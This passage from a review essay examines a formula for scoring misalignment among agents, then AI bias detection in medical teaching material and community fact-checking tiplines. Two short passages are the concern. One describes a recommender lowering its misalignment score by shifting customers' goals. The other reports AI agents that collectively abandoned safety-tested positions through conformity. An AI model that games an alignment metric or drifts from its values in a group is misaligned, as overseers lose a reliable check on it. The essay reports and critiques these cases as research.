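- **Pr(1 | A, p)** is the misalignment score, where the 1 stands for "misaligned".
- **A** is the set of agents, and |A| is how many there are.
- **p** is the problem area.
- **g₁ and g₂** are the goals that the two agents in a pair hold in that area.
- **c(g₁, g₂)** is the probability that the two goals are incompatible, from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). An agent with no goal conflicts with nobody.
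- **w₁ and w₂** are the weights, from 0 to 1, that show how much each of the two agents cares about the area.

The sum counts each pair of different agents twice, once in each order, and |A| × (|A| − 1) is the number of ordered pairs. The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights. It is zero if either agent doesn't care, whereas an ordinary average of 1 and 0 would still be 0.5. The overall score is the average of the scores for all the problem areas.

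The formula gives a score of 0 for a group made up only of bots and their operators, and a higher score once their targets join the group. The 2022 talk also described misalignment over the bots' activity as high across the whole population of Earth. The formula supports that only if the bots and their allies are very numerous. If 1,000 bots operate in a population of a million and conflict completely with everyone else, a random pair will conflict only 0.2% of the time, however much damage the bots do.

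### A worked example from online shopping

Kierans and colleagues illustrate the formula with a customer, a large retailer and the retailer's recommender system. The customer first orders groceries through an app, which saves them time by suggesting their usual items. Late one night, the app steers the customer to holiday decorations on clearance. The customer buys things they don't want, feels guilty and returns them.

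For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price (weight 0.8) and the retailer wants to increase its net profits (0.9). For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (0.6) and the retailer wants to move inventory (0.7). The recommender tries to maximise the value of the basket at checkout in both areas, with a weight of 1. The authors set every conflict in the grocery area at 0.1 and gave the household area much larger ones:

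| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.085 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.324 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1) = 0.089 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1) = 0.697 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1) = 0.095 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1) = 0.251 |
| Sum | 0.269 | 1.272 |
| Sum with each pair counted twice | 0.538 | 2.544 |
| Divided by 3 × 2 | **0.09** | **0.42** |

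The overall score is the average of the two areas, 0.26, which describes neither one well. This supports the paper's case for looking at problem areas separately. The example also shows that a recommender can be misaligned with the retailer that owns it, because it counts a sale at checkout while the retailer pays for the return.

The authors note that the scores match their intuition that the three agents are better aligned on groceries. But they chose the weights and conflicts themselves, so the inputs already reflected that intuition. If the conflict between customer and recommender over household goods were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the household score would fall to 0.32, still well above the grocery score. The ranking of the two areas is therefore fairly robust, but the exact figures mean little until someone measures the inputs. The authors leave open how to learn an agent's goals.

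### What the simulations found

Kierans and colleagues simulated populations of up to 1,000 agents to see how the score behaves in larger groups. In the first experiments, they assigned goals at random and made every pair of different goals conflict completely. Scores were erratic in small populations because chance could give nearly everyone the same goal. As the population grew, the score settled at (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of goals. This value is 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five, regardless of the number of problem areas.

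This value is the limit for a large population divided equally among the *k* goals, and small groups can exceed it. Two agents with opposite goals score 1 because the only possible pair is in conflict. Ten agents split evenly score 0.56, and a hundred split evenly score 0.51. A couple who disagree about money can therefore score about twice as high as an evenly divided country, so comparing the scores of groups of very different sizes makes little sense.

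Other experiments varied how much agents cared and how strongly their goals clashed:

- When the agents on one side of a two-sided conflict stopped caring about it, misalignment in that area fell to zero.
- Misalignment was highest when the groups were equal in size, and it fell as more agents adopted the same goal.
- Populations with the same average level of conflict got similar scores, whether the conflict was moderate everywhere or severe in one area and mild in another.

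All of these results follow from the formula. The simulated agents don't talk, bargain or learn, so the experiments show that the score behaves as its designers intended, but they don't show that it predicts anything about real groups.

The paper's other case study suggests that the third result could hide a serious danger. An autonomous car meets a pedestrian unexpectedly, and the problem areas are eight kinds of traffic event, from hitting the pedestrian to running a stop sign. If the car and pedestrian conflict completely over how to avoid each event, the score for hitting the pedestrian is 0.70. Averaging across all eight areas lowers the score to 0.21, because the pedestrian cares little about the other seven. In a population of 1,000, half cars and half pedestrians, it falls to 0.11, because half of all random pairs are two cars or two pedestrians.

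An earlier version of this example, in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), had a more basic problem. It gave the car and the pedestrian the same goal of avoiding a collision, which means zero conflict by the paper's own definition, but it dropped the conflict term and still reported a misalignment of 0.70. The published version fixes this by assuming that the two may disagree about how to avoid the collision, but it again assumes the degree of conflict.

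### Why power and time matter for recommender systems

The formula gives every agent the same chance of selection, so a platform counts for no more than one of its users. The paper lists this among the model's constraints and discusses how to remove it in an appendix. The shopping example includes one agent of each kind, and adding more is easy, according to the paper.

The problem appears if the same retailer and recommender serve 100 customers, all with the same goals and weights as the first. The household score drops from 0.42 to 0.02, even though the recommender now leads a hundred people to buy things they don't want. The score drops because nearly every random pair now consists of two customers, whose goals don't conflict. But these customers never meet, while the recommender interacts with all of them. Counting only the pairs that include the recommender would give a score of 0.69,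 which reflects the actual conflict much better.

Social media has the same structure, with one ranking system choosing what millions of people see. The 2024 version of the paper included an example closer to social media, which was later dropped. In it, an American and an Italian both want to take part in a forum moderated by an AI system. They disagree about gun control and agree about immigration. If the moderator was trained mostly on American data, it may classify an ordinary Italian opinion on guns as extreme and delete it. The formula treats the conflict between the moderator and the Italian user as symmetrical, even though only the moderator can silence the other.

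*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) offers a different measure, which does identify the person or system that controls a decision. The measure is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the controller's objectives and those of each affected agent. The paper also distinguishes alignment from authorisation, since a benevolent controller may share everyone's objectives even if no one chose it. That distinction would be useful for platforms, whose users rarely have a say in how the feed works.

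The lab's model also treats people's goals as fixed, but engagement ranking may change what people want. If the late-night customer stops minding impulse purchases, and the weight on those purchases falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the household score drops from 0.42 to 0.22. By this measure, the recommender has become better aligned by wearing the customer down. This would matter a great deal if engineers trained a system to lower its score, a use that Kierans and colleagues had in mind in 2024. They noticed a similar problem with the car, which could reduce its misalignment with the pedestrian by giving less weight to avoiding other vehicles. They proposed including more of the people affected, which would help with the car but not with a customer whose own goals have shifted.

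Recent work on groups of AI agents casts further doubt on treating goals as fixed. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues that alignment has to be a dynamic and social process. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents that passed safety tests individually adopted the opposite positions as a group. The researchers added some stubborn agents to a population of 50, waited until the others had conformed, and then removed the stubborn ones. The others kept their new positions. A misalignment score for those 50 agents alone would be close to zero before and after the shift, because they agreed with one another both times. The score would show the change only if the population also included the people whose values the agents had abandoned.

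## Detecting biased health information and working with communities

Contention measures how divided a population is over a claim, but a claim can do harm even when few people dispute it. For example, a lecturer may pass on a biased generalisation about patients to medical students without anyone noticing. In *Fairness via AI*, Dori-Hacohen, Montenegro and colleagues (2021) proposed using AI to find and reduce this kind of bias in the information people receive.

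### Fairness via AI and bisinformation

Most research on fairness in AI tries to expose and correct bias in AI systems. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues think this approach is limited because models learn from data about an unequal society. Engineers have to keep correcting a model, and at best it becomes as fair as the society it learned from. The researchers would rather use AI to address the source of the bias. They also wanted to build bias detection into the recommender systems that choose which health content people see online.

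The limit is less strict than they suggest, because engineers can deliberately make a model treat groups more equally than its data would lead it to. Their own approach has a similar limit, since a program that detects bias learns from people's labels and will tend to miss whatever the labellers missed.

Dori-Hacohen and her colleagues use the word "bisinformation" for biased information, which may be true or false, whereas misinformation is always false. For example, a lecture slide might give the correct rate of an illness in one racial group but leave out income, racism and other social causes, so students may conclude that the difference is biological. Some claims are both bisinformation and misinformation, such as the salt gene hypothesis, the long-debunked idea that Black Americans are prone to high blood pressure because slavery favoured the survival of people whose bodies retained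 salt.

A fact-checker could refute the salt gene hypothesis but would have to rate the slide as accurate. Bisinformation is harder to define than misinformation because calling the slide biased requires judging which missing facts matter.

Two grants paid for the research. One, from a fund at the National Board of Medical Examiners, supported BRICC (Bias Reduction in Curricular Content), which deals with teaching material. The other, from NSF and Amazon, supported BRIMI (Bias Reduction in Medical Information), which was meant to cover websites and social media. The lab announced the BRIMI grant in March 2022 in UConn's *Announcing BRIMI*, and Healthcare IT News' *NSF and Amazon award $1M for healthcare AI integrity* reported the amount as $392,994. In her project summary, *FAI*, Dori-Hacohen promised guidelines on which false or biased claims to tackle first, tools for medical schools, and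 a Twitter bot that would flag biased or false medical claims.

### How BRICC finds biased passages

The University of Washington's medical school had a mandate to remove bias from its curriculum, and reading everything by hand is slow. Salavati, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Biases towards Minoritized Populations in Medical Curricular Content via Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that narrows down what experts have to read:

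1. The team collected two years of the school's teaching material, 509 PDF files with 12,647 pages.
2. Annotators, all at least at the level of fourth-year medical students, marked passages that mention a social group. Following a manual of more than 20 pages, they coded passages as biased, potentially biased or not biased. At least two people reviewed each piece of content, and they failed to agree on only 73 passages.
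3. The researchers kept the six most common of 17 types of bias: sex, gender, race, ethnicity, age and geography. They counted potentially biased and undecided passages as biased, because an expert should look at those too. This gave them 1,116 biased passages and 2,989 others.
4. They added 4,391 sentences that the annotators had left unmarked but that contained a word for a social group, as further examples of unbiased text.
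5. They trained classifiers on some of the documents and tested them on the rest, rotating the documents until they had tested on all of them.
6. In the finished system, an expert reviews each passage that the classifier flags and decides whether it needs changing.

A module on skin cancer included the claim that the disease is rarer but often deadlier in "patients of color." Annotators coded the passage as racially biased, and one objected that the claim had no source and lumped all minorities together. In another passage, the problem was a question about whether a patient's travelling companions had fallen ill in Brazil, when Brazil had no bearing on the case.

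These examples show how broad the category is. Many potentially biased passages would have been acceptable with a proper citation, and a classifier that processes one excerpt at a time can't check whether the source appears on the next slide.

### What the classifiers catch and miss

Salavati and colleagues built their classifiers on DistilBERT, a compact language model. One was trained to detect bias of any type. An ensemble combined six classifiers, one for each type of bias, and flagged a passage if any of them did. A multi-task model learned all of these tasks at once. The baseline used decision trees with an older method of representing words as numbers.

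Precision is the share of flagged passages that the annotators also counted as biased, and recall is the share of biased passages that the classifier flags. The F1 score gives the two equal weight. The F2 score, 5PR / (4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, gives more weight to recall. AUC, which Jang and colleagues used on Wikipedia articles, is a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns of the table convert precision and recall into approximate numbers of passages, based on the 1,116 biased ones.

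| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F2 | AUC | Biased passages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.504 | 0.812 | 0.717 | 0.923 | 210 | 890 |
| Single classifier, trained only on the added unbiased sentences | 0.314 | 0.925 | 0.665 | 0.880 | 80 | 2,260 |
| Ensemble | 0.232 | 0.936 | 0.580 | – | 70 | 3,460 |
| Multi-task model | 0.624 | 0.479 | 0.495 | 0.869 | 580 | 320 |
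| Baseline | 0.263 | 0.454 | 0.396 | 0.709 | 610 | 1,420 |

The single classifier did best overall, with an AUC 27.8% higher than the best version of the baseline (0.722). Separate classifiers for each type of bias had AUCs from about 0.90 for geography to 0.95 for sex.

The team favours recall because a missed passage stays in the course and reaches the next class of students, while a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time. But the ensemble catches about 140 more biased passages than the single classifier and raises about 2,570 more false alarms, and a reviewer who has dismissed many false alarms in a row may start dismissing correct flags. Salavati and colleagues warn medical schools against leaving the reviewing to staff from under-represented groups. They did not measure how much time the system saves.

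False alarms would be more of a problem at a school with less bias in its material. The single classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of the unbiased passages. If only 50 passages in 1,000 were biased, it would find about 41 of them and wrongly flag about 115 others. All the training material came from one school, so the classifier might also do worse on another school's slides.

### A second attempt with other models

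Some of the added sentences were irrelevant, because a search for "white" finds passages about the white matter of the spinal cord as well as white patients. In *Towards Fairer Health Recommendations*, Butts, Emdad and colleagues (2024) worried that a classifier could score well by learning to recognise the subject of race instead of bias. They used the same 4,105 annotated excerpts and trained a filter to remove the irrelevant sentences. The filter was right 94% of the time, though it rated a sentence about the American Heart Association's guidelines as almost certain to concern race or ethnicity.

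They then trained four language models on the filtered data and gave the task to a fifth, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, through written instructions alone:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.692 | 0.650 | 0.674 | 0.927 |
| DistilBERT | 0.605 | 0.649 | 0.626 | 0.639 | 0.921 |
| BioBERT, trained on biomedical text | 0.581 | 0.620 | 0.599 | 0.611 | 0.904 |
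| TinyLlama | 0.675 | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.569 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4o mini, no examples | 0.367 | 0.260 | 0.303 | 0.274 | – |
| GPT-4o mini, with examples | 0.259 | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.480 | – |
| Single classifier from Salavati and colleagues | 0.504 | 0.812 | 0.615 | 0.717 | 0.923 |

The filter made no clear difference. RoBERTa's F2 score was 0.661 without it and 0.674 with it, which is within the margin of error. RoBERTa raised fewer false alarms than the earlier classifier, roughly 490 against 890, but missed more biased passages, about 340 against 210. Because the team preferred recall, the earlier classifier was still the better choice. The two have nearly the same AUC, though, so lowering RoBERTa's threshold for flagging a passage might close the gap. Butts and colleagues report that the earlier work achieved a recall of 0.925 at a precision of 0.504, but those figures come from two different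 versions of the classifier. The version with 0.925 recall had a precision of only 0.314.

They concluded that large language models are unsuitable for detecting bias. This conclusion was too broad even in 2024, because they had prompted one small model with a few sentences of instructions, while the human annotators had training and a long manual. Much stronger models have appeared since, and a fair test would give one of them the manual. In an August 2025 revision of the BRICC paper, Salavati and colleagues still report 0.923 as the best AUC.

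### Fact-checking with the communities concerned

BRICC relies on medical experts to recognise bias, but outside a medical school, the people who receive a misleading message may understand it best. Dori-Hacohen and Hale (2022) organised a panel on this problem, *Information Ecosystem Threats in Minoritized Communities*, at SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval. Their main example was the hate and misinformation aimed at Asian American and Pacific Islander communities during COVID-19. Mainstream fact-checkers and academics largely overlooked it because it circulated in many languages and on less familiar platforms, and because outsiders lacked the cultural context to see how it manipulated people.

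Co·Insights, a project with a $5.75 million NSF contract, puts this idea into practice. Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers, leads it, and Scott Hale, Meedan's director of research, is its principal investigator. Hale, Garimella and Dori-Hacohen (2024), in *Misinformation Mitigation Praxis*, list four community partners:

- **Piyaoba** serves Chinese Americans with alerts and fact-checks. It belongs to the civil rights group Chinese for Affirmative Action.
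- **Tayo** collects data and checks facts for Filipino Americans, and had run a tipline for more than three years by 2024.
- **Viet Fact Check** is a network of volunteers who publish in English and Vietnamese.
- **DesiFacts** checks claims that spread on WhatsApp and publishes in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and English.

FactCheck.org and five universities also take part.

A tipline is a number or account to which people can forward a suspicious message. Tiplines matter on WhatsApp because encryption prevents outsiders from seeing people's messages. If someone forwards a message in Tagalog claiming that a herbal tea cures diabetes, software looks for an existing fact-check of the same claim, a task known as claim matching. It typically turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close the vectors are. Texts with similar meanings should have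 close vectors even if they are in different languages. If a fact-check is close enough, the tipline can send it back at once. Otherwise, a human fact-checker can look into the claim.

Claim matching involves the same trade-off as BRICC. With a strict threshold, people miss answers that already exist, but with a loose one they can get an answer to a different question. Software can easily confuse "the tea cures diabetes" with "the tea does not cure diabetes", which shares nearly all its words.

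Meedan's system uses software to distribute fact-checks written by people. More than 50 organisations use the system, which serves over 230,000 people a year. Those figures cover all of Meedan's tiplines, so they don't measure how many people Co·Insights reaches.

Hale and colleagues found it hard to work across disciplines and with outside organisations during the project's first two and a half years. They recommend interviewing and observing partners to learn their needs before building anything. They favour "pre-bunking", which means warning people about a common false story before they meet it. They also use language models to produce labelled training data quickly when a new topic comes up. Their paper is a three-page outline of a conference talk, so it lists these lessons without giving the evidence for them. They describe misinformation that crosses languages and platforms as among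 the problems still open.

### Who decides what counts as biased

A tool that flags "bias" gives power to whoever defines the word. In Salavati and colleagues' approach, the software points out passages, experts review them, and each medical school chooses what to change. They say the software should never decide what is biased, and nobody should use the results to punish teachers.

This is a good safeguard against software errors, but it doesn't settle disputes over the definition. The annotators' manual contains judgments that some doctors would reject, such as when to write "male" instead of "men", and the classifier learns those judgments too. The annotators' high rate of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person trained them all and they discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

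Hale and colleagues argue instead that Co·Insights can avoid paternalism only if solutions come from the affected communities rather than outsiders. Community fact-checkers probably have more credibility than a distant institution, but a community can be as divided as a country, and Chinese Americans who dislike a civil rights group's politics may not trust its fact-checks.

Republicans in Congress made a more serious charge in February 2024, when a report by House investigators accused NSF of paying for AI tools that could censor speech. Co·Insights was among the report's targets, according to The Washington Times (2024). House Democrats called the report an attempt to intimidate scientists, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024). The charge fits a tipline poorly, since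 a tipline answers people who ask and deletes nothing. It is stronger against the 2021 proposal to put bias detection inside recommender systems, where a contested judgment could reduce a post's audience without its author or readers knowing.

### Effects on readers, patients and feeds

None of these papers measured an effect on readers, patients or the output of a recommender system. The BRICC scores measure how well software reproduces the annotators' judgments. To study whether better slides lead to better treatment, a medical school could revise some courses before others and compare how the students handle the same test cases.

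The projects also don't directly address the problem that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described. BRICC's classifiers have only been used on teaching material, and Salavati and colleagues left online articles, social media and patient records for later. Tiplines reach people in private chats, where messages aren't ranked by engagement. Both could still help in a pandemic if fairer treatment made patients more willing to trust their doctors, or if a quick reply stopped someone from passing on a rumour. To test the link with recommender systems directly, researchers could add a bias classifier to a browser extension like those in the feed experiments and see what happens when it moves flagged health posts down.

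### The 2025 funding cuts

NSF cut funding for part of this work in April 2025. It announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech, and within days it cancelled more than 400 grants of various kinds, according to Miller and Zimmer (2025) in The New York Times. Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* reported that one of them was Dori-Hacohen's grant for using AI to detect and reduce biased or false health information that hurts minority groups. This description matches BRIMI's almost word for word. She called the decision "disheartening" and said it conflicted with NSF's legal mission to improve Americans' lives.

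BRIMI began in 2022 with a three-year plan, so the lab had probably already spent much of the money. But the grant was meant for research on websites and social media, the part of the programme closest to recommender systems. Indicator doesn't mention Co·Insights, but it had replies from only 28 researchers, so the omission isn't evidence that the project kept its funding. In 2024, Hale and colleagues said they planned to keep Co·Insights running after its NSF contract ended.

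A lost grant would have been hard to replace with UConn's own funds. By October 2025, the university had lost $41 million to terminated grants and unexpected non-renewals (Bedigian, 2026, *Federal research cuts hit UConn*). Its emergency fund had made 12 awards totaling $1.6 million, each for less than a year. AuCoDe, which had been developing BRICC's classifiers and had also been part of Co·Insights, had closed in 2023.
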